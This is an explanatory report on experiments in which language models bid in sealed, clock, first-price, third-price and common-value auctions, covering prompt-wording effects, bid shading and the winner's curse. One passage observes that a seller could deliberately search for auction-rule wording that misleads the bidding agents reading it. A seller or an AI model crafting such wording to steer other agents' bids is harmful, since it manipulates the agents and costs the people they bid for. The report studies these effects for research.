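Zhu and colleagues tested twenty wording changes on their four older models, keeping the sealed second-price format fixed. The error is the average distance in dollars between bid and value, so overbids and underbids don't cancel out. The starting error differs slightly between rows because the tests used different sets of unmodified prompts. The last column gives the estimated share of findings that would be false alarms if one accepted that result and every stronger one, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

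| Change to the prompt | Error before | Error after | Corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 | 0.068 |
| "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" | $3.20 | $1.95 | 0.068 |
| All bidders are rational and know it; what would they all do? | $3.16 | $2.13 | 0.027 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 | 0.93 |
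| List the rivals' possible bids and your best response | $3.24 | $3.28 | 0.93 |
| Restate the payment as a "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 | 0.93 |
| What will the others bid? | $3.16 | $3.93 | 0.027 |
| What do the others think you will bid? | $3.16 | $3.87 | 0.36 |
| You are risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 | 0.027 |

The best prompt described two paths. On one, your bid is the highest, so you win and pay the second-highest bid. On the other, your bid is lower, so you lose and pay nothing. It then added that your bid determines which path you are on but not how much you pay. All four models bid better with this prompt. The shorter "IF you win" prompt, which makes the same point without the two paths, also helped all four.

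Both prompts include the fact that makes truthful bidding safe. Prompts that asked the model to work this out, by considering worst cases or listing rivals' possible bids, had no clear effect. Anyone who can add that fact to their own agent's prompt could instead tell the agent to bid its value. The fact is more useful to a seller, who can put it in the rules that every bidder's agent reads.

Asking about rivals usually made bids worse. When the prompt asked "What do you expect the other players to do?", all four models bid further from their value. A bidder in a second-price auction does not need to forecast rivals' bids, and these models tended to bid lower when they did. Asking what others expect from the bidder made bids worse for three of the four models and better for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the prompts that mention rivals, the one about common rationality was the exception. It asks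 whether there is a strategy that all rational bidders would settle on, which points towards the textbook answer, and the plans written under it discussed rivals less often.

The risk-averse persona, which told the model it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, did the most harm. Truthful bidding is best for any attitude to risk, so the persona should have changed nothing. Instead, all four models bid further from their value, and the average bid was $4.71 too low. If that shortfall were the same share of every value, the bidder would give up about 10% of its expected profit against two truthful rivals, compared with about 3% under the plain rules. A risk-seeking persona led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 above its value on average but had much less effect on the other models. Telling an agent to be careful or bold with money may therefore change bids that shouldn't depend on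 its attitude to risk.

The same approach worked outside auctions. Zhu and colleagues had the models act as students ranking four schools under a procedure in which an honest ranking is a dominant strategy. The models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Explaining that a rejection only passes a student on to the next choice cut this to 0.2%, while asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8%.

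These results are less certain than the size of the effects suggests. Zhu and colleagues named the two-path prompt and the "IF you win" prompt among their four main comparisons, and each is statistically significant when tested on its own, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.015. Neither is significant after correcting for all twenty changes, as the table shows. Each model also ran each condition only once. The findings do hold when the many duplicate plans are removed.

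The study also tested only four models. When Zhu and colleagues treated each model as a single observation, none of the effects with a corrected p-value below 0.05 stayed significant, and neither did the effects of the two helpful prompts. That test is hard to pass with so few models, because even if a prompt had no real effect and each model moved up or down at random, all four would move the same way one time in eight. The direction of the main effects is believable, but their size could be quite different in another set of models.

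### A rewording that misled a newer model

The "price to win" prompt describes the second-price rule correctly. Your price to win is the highest bid by any other player, and if you bid more than that, you win and pay it. Economists have proposed describing the auction this way to show people that their bid doesn't set the price. Zhang notes that it didn't change truthful bidding in people. The older models bid slightly worse with it, but the difference was well within chance.

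Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini weren't affected. This wording produced most of the plans in which Claude Sonnet 5 calculated the first-price equilibrium bid and used it in a second-price auction. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of value, and using it against two truthful rivals reduces expected profit by about 26%.

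The new wording removed the phrase "second-highest" from the payment rule, and the model may rely on such phrases to recognise the auction. This explanation fits the results, but one prompt can't prove it, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini didn't make the mistake when given the same wording.

The other rewordings neither helped nor hurt the newer models, which made almost no errors anyway. A seller who tested the "price to win" wording on people or older models would have found nothing wrong with it. To find the problem, the seller would have had to test the wording on the model that was going to bid. The misleading effect was accidental here, but a seller could look for such wording on purpose.

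### Better bids without better explanations

In Zhu and colleagues' data, the older models bid better after an explanation but did not explain themselves any better. Their program did not detect the point of the "IF you win" prompt in any of the 600 plans written under it. The share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule went from 3.9% to 2.8%, which is no real change. Under the two-path prompt, the average error fell by more than half, but 32.7% of plans mentioned the second price, compared with 33.0% without the prompt.

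The prompt about worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. With this prompt, plans that discussed the worst case led to errors as large as plans that didn't. Only the question about others' bids and the risk-averse persona clearly changed both the wording they targeted and the bids, and both made the bids worse.

In the clock auction, Claude 3.5 Haiku could also follow the right strategy without stating it. Its leaving prices were 27 cents from value when its plan included the rule of staying while the price is below value, and 43 cents from value when it didn't. Both gaps are smaller than one step of the clock. Among the older models, between 34% and 85% of clock plans included the rule, depending on the model.

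Someone who judged these prompts by reading the agents' plans would have wrongly concluded that the worst-case prompt worked and the "IF you win" prompt didn't. Claude Sonnet 5's bidding mistakes are harder to catch this way, because its algebra was correct but was for a different auction.

The plans are still useful, because a supervisor can read the dollar amount in a plan to see what an agent is about to bid. Explanations also improve from older models to newer ones. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label a sample of plans, and it found a reason why truthful bidding is safe in 2.7% of the older models' plans and 45% of the newer ones'. But a change in how a given model explains itself is weak evidence that its bids have changed, and to find out whether they have, one has to compare the bids with the right answer.

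The finding is limited because the plans were short, with a median of 68 words, and a program looking for set phrases can miss a point made in other words. Zhu and colleagues estimate that up to 35% of the gain from the "IF you win" prompt, and up to 15% of the gain from the two-path prompt, could still have come through the kinds of understanding they measured. They also saw only what the models wrote before bidding, so a model may have used the explanation without mentioning it.

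### When late bids extend the auction

Sellers also choose when an auction ends. On eBay, an auction closes at a fixed time. Bidders enter the most they are willing to pay, and the site raises their bid automatically, only as far as needed to keep them ahead. Many people wait until the last moments to bid so that rivals have no time to respond, which is called sniping, though in theory they could enter their value at the start and do nothing more. Amazon's early auctions ran longer if a late bid came in, and people sniped much less there.

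Shah and colleagues built a simplified version with three GPT-4o bidders, values from 0 to 99 and ten bidding periods. The bidders took turns to raise their maximum bid or hold, except in the last period, when they acted at the same time so that nobody could respond to a final bid. One version always closed after the tenth period. The other added a period each time the final period produced a new leader.

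Shah and colleagues recorded when the eventual winner last raised its maximum. Under the fixed close, the last raise came in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions (63%). With the extension rule, it came in the last scheduled period in 2 of 30 (7%) and during an extension in one more. The median time of the last raise moved from the tenth period to between the fifth and sixth. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

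This measure doesn't distinguish a bidder that waits until the end from one that raises its maximum a little in every period. But a bidder that kept raising would bid late under both rules, so GPT-4o was at least responding to the rule, and in the same direction as people. Nobody has run this exact set-up with human bidders, so we don't know how often they would snipe in it, and the 63% doesn't show how closely GPT-4o resembles them. The test also covers only one model, from 2024, and a model that enters its true value in the first period would have no reason to bid late under either rule.

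## Do they shade their bids by the right amount in first-price auctions?

In second-price auctions, GPT-4o usually planned to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That plan suits a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. But even in first-price auctions, GPT-4o and the other large models of 2024 and early 2025 shaded their bids only about half as much as they should have. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, shaded by the right amount almost to the cent.

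### How much to shade

Suppose that n bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to a maximum M, and that every rival bids the same fraction k of their own value. A bidder with value v who bids b beats a given rival if that rival's value is below b ÷ k, which has a probability of b ÷ (kM). To win, the bidder must beat all n − 1 rivals, so

expected profit = (v − b) × (b ÷ kM)^(n − 1)

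The first factor is the margin, or the profit on winning, and the second is the chance of winning. Raising the bid by 1% raises the chance of winning by about (n − 1)%, because the bidder has n − 1 rivals to beat. It also cuts the margin by b ÷ (v − b) percent. The best bid is the one where these two percentages are equal:

b ÷ (v − b) = n − 1, so b = v × (n − 1) ÷ n

With three bidders, each should bid two-thirds of its value, which is twice its margin. A bidder with a value of $30 bids $20 and keeps a margin of $10 if it wins. Raising that bid by 1%, or 20 cents, would increase its chance of winning by 2% but cut its margin by 2%, so its expected profit would not rise.

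The best bid doesn't depend on k. It is two-thirds of the bidder's own value whether the two rivals bid two-thirds of their values, 82%, or all of it. If everyone bids two-thirds of their value, nobody gains by changing their bid, so this is the equilibrium. It isn't a dominant strategy, because the best bid can change if rivals bid in other ways. The equilibrium bid rises to 80% of value with five bidders and 90% with ten.

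### What the models bid

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, an earlier version of the study that supplies many of the figures so far, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three GPT-4 bidders play five sets of 15 consecutive rounds. In first-price auctions, 82% of the bids were below value, 13% equalled it and 4% were above it. The last two groups, about one bid in six, couldn't make a profit. The rest varied widely and averaged above the equilibrium. Some of the variation was deliberate. One bidder planned to bid 65% of its value, which is almost exactly right, and then added "I'll also introduce random bids occasionally to disrupt predictability."

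The current version uses values from 0 to 49 and single auctions, which give a bidder no reason to disrupt anything. In the table, "too high" means above the equilibrium bid, so a bid can be too high and still be below the bidder's value.

| Bidder | Bids scored | Scaled bid error | Average miss | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 87 | 0.08% | $0.01 | no bid clearly off |
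| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 90 | 24.1% | $3.90 | 98% too high |
| People (reconstructed, groups of five) | – | 24.8% | – | 68% too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 90 | 27.1% | $4.40 | 90% too high |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 285 | 27.6% | $4.50 | 86% too high |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 90 | 38.2% | $6.20 | 82% too low |

If GPT-4o had always bid the same fraction of its value, an error of 27.6% would correspond to bidding 85% of value when the right bid was 67%. The error changed little when Shah and colleagues varied the randomness of the model's output. It was 28.1% with nearly deterministic output and 25.0% with more random output.

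GPT-5 mini is the only reasoning model tested. Claude Sonnet 5 probably knows the bid-shading formula too, since it wrote out the formula in the plans where it mistook a second-price auction for a first-price one. Bids can also be too low when the same two bidders meet repeatedly, as in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

### Choosing a bid when the odds are given

A first-price bidder has to estimate each bid's chance of winning, then weigh that chance against the margin, which is the value minus the bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* tested only the second step. It gave six small, downloadable reasoning models a value and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning for each. The right answer was the bid with the largest product of chance and margin. The chances came from eBay closing prices for Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches,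 and in a second test from a simulated advertising market.

When the researchers stopped each model's reasoning after 768 tokens (word fragments), its wrong answers in the eBay test cost between 7% and 17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned. Arithmetic mistakes explained little of the loss for five of the six models. For a DeepSeek model and three Qwen models, between 40% and 48% of the wrong answers were the highest bid on the menu, compared with about 18% if they had picked wrong bids at random. In one case, Qwen3-4B had already calculated that the right option was the best so far, but it ran out of tokens while checking another and answered with the highest bid. Without the limit, it finished the list and chose correctly.

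With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models recovered between 91% and 100% of the calculator's advantage over a model that doesn't reason. For four of them, the longer reasoning cost at most about a cent per decision. So even small models can weigh the chance of winning against the profit from winning if they have enough tokens to finish reasoning.

The interrupted models err in the same direction as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, towards the bid most likely to win. These older models, which answer without extended reasoning, may err for the same reason, but the test didn't include them. It also didn't show whether a model can estimate the chances by itself when the values don't follow a textbook pattern.

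### What shading too little costs

In a separate, much larger set of auctions, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid 82% of its value on average under first-price rules. For example, a bidder with a value of 30 might face two rivals who follow the equilibrium rule and so never bid above 32.67.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Margin | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 (two-thirds of value) | 37.5% | 10.00 | 3.75 |
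| 24.60 (0.82 of value) | 56.7% | 5.40 | 3.06 |

The higher bid wins 50% more auctions but earns 18% less profit. GPT-4o's typical error in a second-price auction reduces its profit by only about 4%, whereas in a first-price auction every extra dollar in the bid comes out of the winner's profit.

The loss is the same 18% at any value up to about 40. Above that, a bid of 0.82 of value exceeds any bid the rivals could make, so the bidder pays more than it needs to guarantee a win. At a value of 49, the loss is 46%.

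Copies of GPT-4o don't face equilibrium rivals, though, because the others also bid too high. If all three bid 0.82 of their value, a bidder with a value of 30 expects to earn 2.02, a little over half of what it would earn if all three followed the equilibrium rule. The difference goes to the seller, whose average revenue rises from 24.50 to about 30.10. In a second-price auction, three bidders who each bid 0.88 of their value would bring in an average of 21.56. In theory, the two formats bring in the same average revenue, but with these bidders the first-price format would bring in about 40% more.

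### One plan for every payment rule

Zhu and colleagues also gave their models third-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, which is the lowest bid when there are three bidders. In this format, it makes sense to bid above your value. If your value is 30 and your rivals bid 35 and 10, a bid of 30 loses an item that you could have had for 10. The risk is that both rivals bid more than your value, in which case you would lose money by winning. The equilibrium bid, which balances this risk against the potential gain, is twice your value.

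The right bid therefore rises from two-thirds of value to full value to twice the value as the payment rule changes, but the models' average bids, as a fraction of value, hardly changed.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
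| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o's plans hardly changed across auction rules either. It planned to bid below value 66% of the time in first-price auctions, 68% in second-price auctions and 60% in third-price auctions. These figures average over at least 3,600 plans for each rule, written under many different prompts, while the other models' figures rest on 150 to 330 plans each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.98 is hard to reconcile with its 24.1% error in Shah and colleagues' auctions, since bidding 0.98 of value would mean an error of about 47%. Differences in the prompts could explain the gap, as could a few very high bids on low-value items that pulled the average up.

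GPT-4o bid lower under first-price rules, but only by 6% of value, compared with the 33% that theory predicts. That change is too small for a bidder that works out its bid from the payment rule. A habit of bidding a little below value explains the results better, and in a first-price auction that habit happens to move bids in the right direction.

However, this habit doesn't lead to the right amount of shading. GPT-4o's bid of $33.90 on a value of $34 cost it almost nothing in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction against equilibrium rivals, the same bid would always win but earn only $0.10, while the equilibrium bid of $22.67 would earn $5.46 on average.

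The 2025 version of Shah and colleagues' study also included an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their own bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. Lobbying contests work somewhat like this. Bidders should be far more cautious than in a first-price auction, because losers pay too. With three bidders and values from 0 to 99, the equilibrium bid is (2/3) × value³ / 99². A bidder with a value of 60 should bid about 15, compared with 40 in a first-price auction, and the average bid should be half as high.

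GPT-4 bid less in all-pay auctions than in the other three formats, but its all-pay bids were not significantly different from its first-price bids (p = 0.26). About 5% of its all-pay bids were at or above value, which guarantees no profit in this format. Shah and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people also bid too much in all-pay auctions. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, searched for direct comparisons between models and people in this format and found none.

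In third-price auctions, 42% of GPT-4's bids in the 2025 version were below value. These were mistakes, because bidding below value in that format is never better than bidding value. The bids can't be scored against the equilibrium, in which bidders bid twice their value, because the rules capped bids at 99 and bidders with values above 49.50 couldn't bid that much.

These experiments don't include the descending auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) explains that with private values it poses the same problem as a sealed first-price auction, since waiting for a lower price raises both the profit from winning and the risk of losing. The clock that helped models so much in ascending auctions would probably help less here, because a bidder still has to weigh profit against the risk of losing at each price. A bidder that settles for a small profit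 would accept too early.

### Why people bid too high, and whether models do it for the same reason

People in first-price auction experiments also bid above the equilibrium, and economists have usually attributed this to risk aversion. A bidder who dislikes risk gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. The 2025 version offered the same explanation for GPT-4's bids.

We can use the derivation above to work out how much risk aversion that would take. Suppose a profit of x is worth x^r to the bidder, where r is below 1. The best bid is then (n − 1) ÷ (n − 1 + r) of value, if the rivals bid in the same way. For this to reach 0.82 with three bidders, r has to be about 0.44, and a bidder with that r would pay only about $2 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Zhu and colleagues described a risk-averse persona to their models that would pay $4 for the same toss, and its best bid would be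 only 0.73 of value.

Risk aversion also fails to explain GPT-4o's low bids in second-price auctions, because truthful bidding is best there for any attitude to risk when the bidder knows its value. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026) shows that risk aversion makes high bids more attractive in first-price auctions and can favour lower bids in second-price ones, which looks like GPT-4o's pattern, but the second effect doesn't arise when the value is known. The habit of bidding a little below value accounts for both the high bids in first-price auctions and the low bids in second-price ones.

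Regret could also explain how people shade their bids. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2008) varied whether bidders saw the profit they had missed when they lost and how much more than necessary they had paid when they won. They expected people who saw both to bid less than people who saw only their missed profits. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran this experiment with language models. Regret can't explain the bids in Shah and colleagues' single auctions, because a bidder never learns the result.

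### Three tests of likeness to people

Shah and colleagues ask whether models and people make errors of the same size and in the same direction, and whether the same auction formats are hard for both.

In first-price auctions, the errors look similar in size, at 24% to 28% for the three large older models and 24.8% for people. However, Shah and colleagues simulated the human figure from the straight line that best fits the bids in John Kagel and Dan Levin's experiment, adding random noise to match how often people bid above value and above the equilibrium. They tried 2,000 variations that the published figures allow and got human errors from 22.3% to 27.3%.

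The people bid in groups of five, where a bidder who never shades has an error of 25%. Shah and colleagues describe the human bids as essentially equal to value. GPT-4o faced two rivals and shaded by about half the right amount. The errors are nearly equal even though the bidding was rather different, so Shah and colleagues were right not to test whether the errors match in size.

People bid too high in both first-price and second-price auctions. The three large older models also bid too high in first-price auctions, but mostly too low in second-price auctions. Llama 3 8B bid too low in both.

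For the ranking test, Shah and colleagues sort five private-value formats by the size of the error. For people, the order from hardest to easiest is first-price, second-price with partly shared values, closed clock, second-price with independent values, and open clock. For each pair of formats, they check whether the model and people agree on which is harder. The score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4o agrees with people on eight of the ten pairs, for a score of 0.60. Both disagreements involve the closed clock, which ranks as easier for GPT-4o than for people.

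A score of 0.60 is moderate, since a random ordering of the five formats would match the human order at least that well about one time in nine. The most consistent part of the ranking is that first-price auctions are harder than second-price ones, which was true for GPT-4o at every setting and also for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

But a bidder that always bids the same fraction f of its value could produce the same ranking without finding either format harder. For f between two-thirds and 1, its error is 1 − f in a second-price auction and 1.5f − 1 in a first-price auction with three bidders. The first-price error is larger when f is above 0.8, and most of the average fractions in the table of payment rules are above 0.8.

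The same arithmetic explains why Llama 3 8B, unlike people, made larger errors in second-price sealed auctions than in first-price ones. A bidder that always offered 43% of its value would have errors of 57% in second-price auctions and 36% in first-price ones. Llama's were 54.9% and 38.2%. The match between the larger models and people may therefore show only that both tend to bid close to value whatever the rules.

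GPT-5 mini fails the ranking test for the opposite reason. Its errors in the two basic sealed formats are 0.08% and 0.20%, too small for their order to be meaningful. Teo argues that in well-known games, models generally retrieve the textbook solution where people use shortcuts. That fits GPT-5 mini but not GPT-4o, whose error in the textbook first-price auction was more than 25%.

### How the claim shrank

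Each version of this research has narrowed the claim that models bid like people. A 2024 workshop abstract, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, reported that GPT-4 showed many of the behavioural traits of human bidders. The 2025 version concluded that models allowed to reason step by step agree with the experimental literature across several classic formats, but noted that GPT-4 bid too low in second-price auctions, where people bid too high.

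According to the September 2026 version, the models do not replicate human bidding. It keeps only the claim about rankings, and only for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The change came from testing more models and putting human and model errors on the same scale. The later version is more reliable.

Shah and colleagues still see a use for simulated bidders. A designer could run several models on candidate auction rules for a few dollars each, discard the rules that look hardest, and test the rest on people. They advise first checking that the models reproduce rankings already known from human experiments, and trusting a result only when several models agree on it. These conditions rule out models that bid as well as GPT-5 mini, so anyone who wants a low-cost substitute for human bidders has to use models from 2024 and early 2025 while they remain available.

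## Do they fall for the winner's curse?

In a common-value auction, a model has only a noisy signal of the item's worth and must work out what winning implies about that signal. GPT-4o overpaid badly in these auctions, and even GPT-5 mini, which bid almost perfectly with private values, made large errors. But a design problem in the main test makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from the winner's curse.

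### Why winning is bad news

Suppose a plot of land holds minerals worth 100 to whoever buys it. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a signal of that value that may be off by up to 20 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Each signal is right on average, so nobody starts with an inflated estimate, unlike some bidders in tests with a series of items. But on average, the highest of the three signals is 110, the middle one is 100 and the lowest is 90.

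If Ana's signal is 110 and everyone bids their signal in a first-price auction, she wins, pays 110 for something worth 100, and loses 10. Before the auction, 110 was a fair estimate. Once she wins, she knows it was the highest of three signals, which tends to be 10 too high.

With n bidders and errors of up to 20, the highest signal is too high by 20 × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1) on average, and the second-highest by 20 × (n − 3) ÷ (n + 1).

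| Bidders | Highest signal, average error | Second-highest signal, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6.67 | –6.67 |
| 3 | +10.00 | 0 |
| 4 | +12.00 | +4.00 |
| 5 | +13.33 | +6.67 |
| 6 | +14.29 | +8.57 |
| 7 | +15.00 | +10.00 |

More bidders make the curse worse because the highest of seven estimates is usually further from the item's true value than the highest of three. A bidder facing more rivals may therefore need to be more cautious, although with private values more rivals call for a higher bid.

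In a first-price auction, a bidder has to bid below her signal both to correct the signal and to leave herself a profit. With three bidders, Ana should take off 10 for each, so she should bid about 90. With seven bidders, the correction grows to 15 and the profit margin shrinks to 5. The total reduction stays at 20, as long as the signal isn't close to the lowest or highest value the item could have.

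In a second-price auction, the winner pays the bid of the second most optimistic bidder. If signals are off by up to 20 and everyone bids their signal, the winner breaks even on average with three bidders and loses 10 on average with seven. In equilibrium, each bidder bids the item's average worth assuming the strongest rival has the same signal, because a small change in the bid affects who wins only in that case. With three bidders, that bid is 6.67 below the signal.

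People often ignore the link between what their rivals bid and what their rivals know. Economists call such bidders cursed. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists evidence of the winner's curse in sales of mineral rights, book publication rights and baseball players' contracts.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes a small 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. A cursed bidder adds 2.50, the average of the other number, to their own, while a bidder in the symmetric equilibrium doubles their own number. A bidder who sees a 1 therefore bids 3.50 if cursed and 2 in equilibrium. Experienced players bid about 1.34 times their number plus 1.99, or 3.33 when they saw a 1, so experience had moved them only slightly from the cursed bid.

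### How the models scored

Shah and colleagues ran common-value auctions with the same five models as before. The figures are error percentages.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People (from published profits) | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 30.2% | 14.8% |
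| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 mini's error was about half that of the larger older models, but with private values it had been below 0.3% in both of these formats. Llama 3 8B, by far the worst of the five with private values, scored about as well as the three large models here. Either the large models lose their advantage when the value is uncertain, or the score doesn't separate good bids from bad ones very well.

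It is also unclear what the score measures. The study's main text describes it as based on profits, which would compare what the winner earned with what equilibrium bidding would have earned. The human figures come straight from published profits. The appendix instead describes the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as in the private-value auctions, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest theoretical bids. The study counts auctions rather than bids for GPT-4o's common-value results, which fits the profit version because each auction has one winner. Under either version, the scores can't be compared directly with the private-value percentages.

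All five models scored worse under first-price rules than under second-price rules, as people do. If the score uses profits, this could happen even if the models bid the same way under both rules. With three bidders, those who always bid their signals would lose 10 per auction under first-price rules and break even under second-price rules.

Most of the figures come from about 30 auctions each, and GPT-4o's come from more than 90. But GPT-4o's first-price error depended heavily on how much randomness Shah and colleagues allowed in its output. The error was 39.0% with nearly deterministic output, 60.0% at the standard setting and 42.9% with more random output. The same changes moved its error in private-value first-price auctions by only about three percentage points. The 60.0% figure is the highest of the three, so it may overstate GPT-4o's usual error.

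### A signal with almost no information

Bidders in this test know that the item is worth between 20 and 29 and that their signals are off by up to 20. An item worth 20 can produce any signal from 0 to 40, and an item worth 29 can produce any signal from 9 to 49. A signal between 9 and 40 is therefore equally likely whatever the item is worth, and a bidder who receives one learns nothing about the value. Bidders receive such a signal 77.5% of the time.

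A careful bidder should mostly ignore the signal and bid a little under 24.50, the average value. This table shows the equilibrium second-price bid with three bidders.

| Signal | Possible values | Equilibrium second-price bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 to 29 | 23.27 |
| 25 | 20 to 29 | 24.17 |
| 40 | 20 to 29 | 24.31 |
| 45 | 25 to 29 | 26.96 |

Changing the signal from 10 to 40 changes the right bid by about one dollar. The equilibrium bid corrects for the winner's curse only slightly, because each bidder's signal carries little information. The test mostly checks whether a model gives the stated range more weight than its signal, which is reasonable to test but is not the winner's curse.

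The theoretical bids in the appendix have the same problem. The first-price formula is the signal minus 20, plus a term that is close to zero for most signals in the usual experiments. It holds only for signals at least 20 above the lowest possible value and at least 20 below the highest. No signal qualifies here, because it would have to be both at least 40 and at most 9. For a signal of 10, the formula gives a bid of about 85 for an item worth at most 29. For second-price auctions, the appendix appears to use the signal itself as the right bid, which would be 45 in the last row of the table, 16 more than the item could be worth.

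If the scores were calculated with these formulas, even a model that bid perfectly would get a large error, so GPT-5 mini's 30.2% doesn't show that it overpaid. The scores also don't show whether its bids were too high or too low. It may have recalled the textbook rule of subtracting 20 and bid 10 on a signal of 30. That would have been too cautious, and it would hardly ever have won against sensible bidders.

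### What the winners lost

Winners' profits are better evidence because they don't depend on a theoretical bid. Shah and colleagues varied the number of GPT-4o bidders from four to seven and recorded the winner's average profit. The table shows these averages, with the share of winners who made a profit in brackets. The last two columns are calculations for comparison, which assume that the values again came from 20 to 29 and the errors from ±20. One is for a bidder who bids the signal, and the other is for a bidder who estimates the item's average value from the signal and the stated range but ignores what winning implies.

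| Bidders | GPT-4o, second-price | GPT-4o, first-price | First-price, bids the signal | First-price, uses the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.30 (58%) | –$2.54 (24%) | –$12.00 | –$0.57 |
| 5 | $0.07 (46%) | –$4.40 (6%) | –$13.33 | –$0.68 |
| 6 | –$2.82 (18%) | –$5.46 (4%) | –$14.29 | –$0.77 |
| 7 | –$2.83 (12%) | –$5.55 (0%) | –$15.00 | –$0.86 |

GPT-4o lost more as the number of bidders rose, as the winner's curse predicts. It lost money in first-price auctions of every size, but in second-price auctions only with six or seven bidders. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin in which human winners of first-price auctions lost $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The two experiments used different values, so only the direction of the results is comparable. Even the direction is uncertain for small groups, because the 2025 version of the study summarised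 Kagel and Levin's experiment as showing hardly any curse with three or four bidders.

The winner's curse explains little of GPT-4o's loss in this design, as the last column shows. With four bidders, a bidder who used the stated range but did not account for the curse would lose 57 cents, while GPT-4o lost $2.54. With seven bidders, GPT-4o's average winning bid was about 30, though the item could be worth at most 29. A bidder could avoid that mistake without considering what winning implies about the item's value.

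GPT-4o bid well below its high signals, but not far enough below to avoid losses. If it had bid its raw signal, it would have lost five times as much with four bidders. With more bidders, the highest signal is further above the true value, so any bidding rule that only partly corrects for this loses more. Losses would therefore rise with the number of bidders whether or not GPT-4o understood that winning suggests its signal was too high.

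The 2025 version of the study is a better test, although it used older GPT-4 models. The item was worth between 20 and 79 and signals were again off by up to 20, so most signals carried real information. Groups of two to six bidders played 15 rounds of second-price auctions and saw the results of each round. They tended to bid their signals, without bidding less to allow for the highest signal usually being too high. The median winner's profit fell as the number of bidders rose and was more often negative in the larger groups, as it would be for bidders who bid their raw signals, so GPT-4 does seem to have fallen for the winner's curse.

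### Bidding against aggressive models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, studied how ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid in common-value auctions against other kinds of bidder. Programs stood in for the human bidders, some following the equilibrium rule and others simulating human behaviour.

Both models bid below their signals, but when the signal was high, they didn't lower their bids enough and suffered from the winner's curse. When the signal was low, they barely allowed for the chance that it was too low. Both errors come from trusting extreme signals too much, since a signal near the top of the range is more likely to be too high than too low, and the reverse holds near the bottom. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, GPT-4o also lowered its bids too little when its signal was high.

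Feedback on past results made the winner's curse less severe but did not remove it. This agrees with the 2025 study, where GPT-4 saw its results and still overpaid. It also makes sense because a bidder learns little from an auction it loses, where it pays nothing, and losing money on a single win looks much like bad luck. A bidder needs many results to see that winning itself predicts a loss.

The study also found that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to language models that bid aggressively. It became a worse reply as the number of bidders and the uncertainty about the value rose. This matters to anyone who bids against these models or designs an auction assuming that bidders follow the equilibrium.

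For example, suppose three people bid in a second-price auction, signals are off by up to $20, and the item's possible values cover a wide range. The equilibrium bid is $6.67 below the signal. If both rivals bid their raw signals, the price is higher than in equilibrium, and a bidder who wins at that price is more likely to have overpaid. The best reply is then to bid $10 below the signal. On average, this earns 70 cents per auction, while the equilibrium bid earns 64 cents and bidding the raw signal earns nothing.

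In first-price auctions, by contrast, the best reply is still to take 20 off the signal when the rivals each take off the same smaller amount. But the less they take off, the less this reply earns. Against two equilibrium bidders, it makes $3.33 per auction. Against two who bid their raw signals, it wins one auction in 24 and makes 21 cents per auction. Those rivals win the rest but lose money on average.

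Rivals who fall for the winner's curse overpay, but the seller gets the money, so a careful bidder can't necessarily profit from their mistakes. How far the best reply moves from the equilibrium bid depends on the pattern of the rivals' errors. ChatGPT and DeepSeek overbid most at high signals, so a fixed discount is only a rough model of them. The models bid against programs, so the study can't show how people would adjust to such rivals.

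### Why GPT-5 mini might stumble

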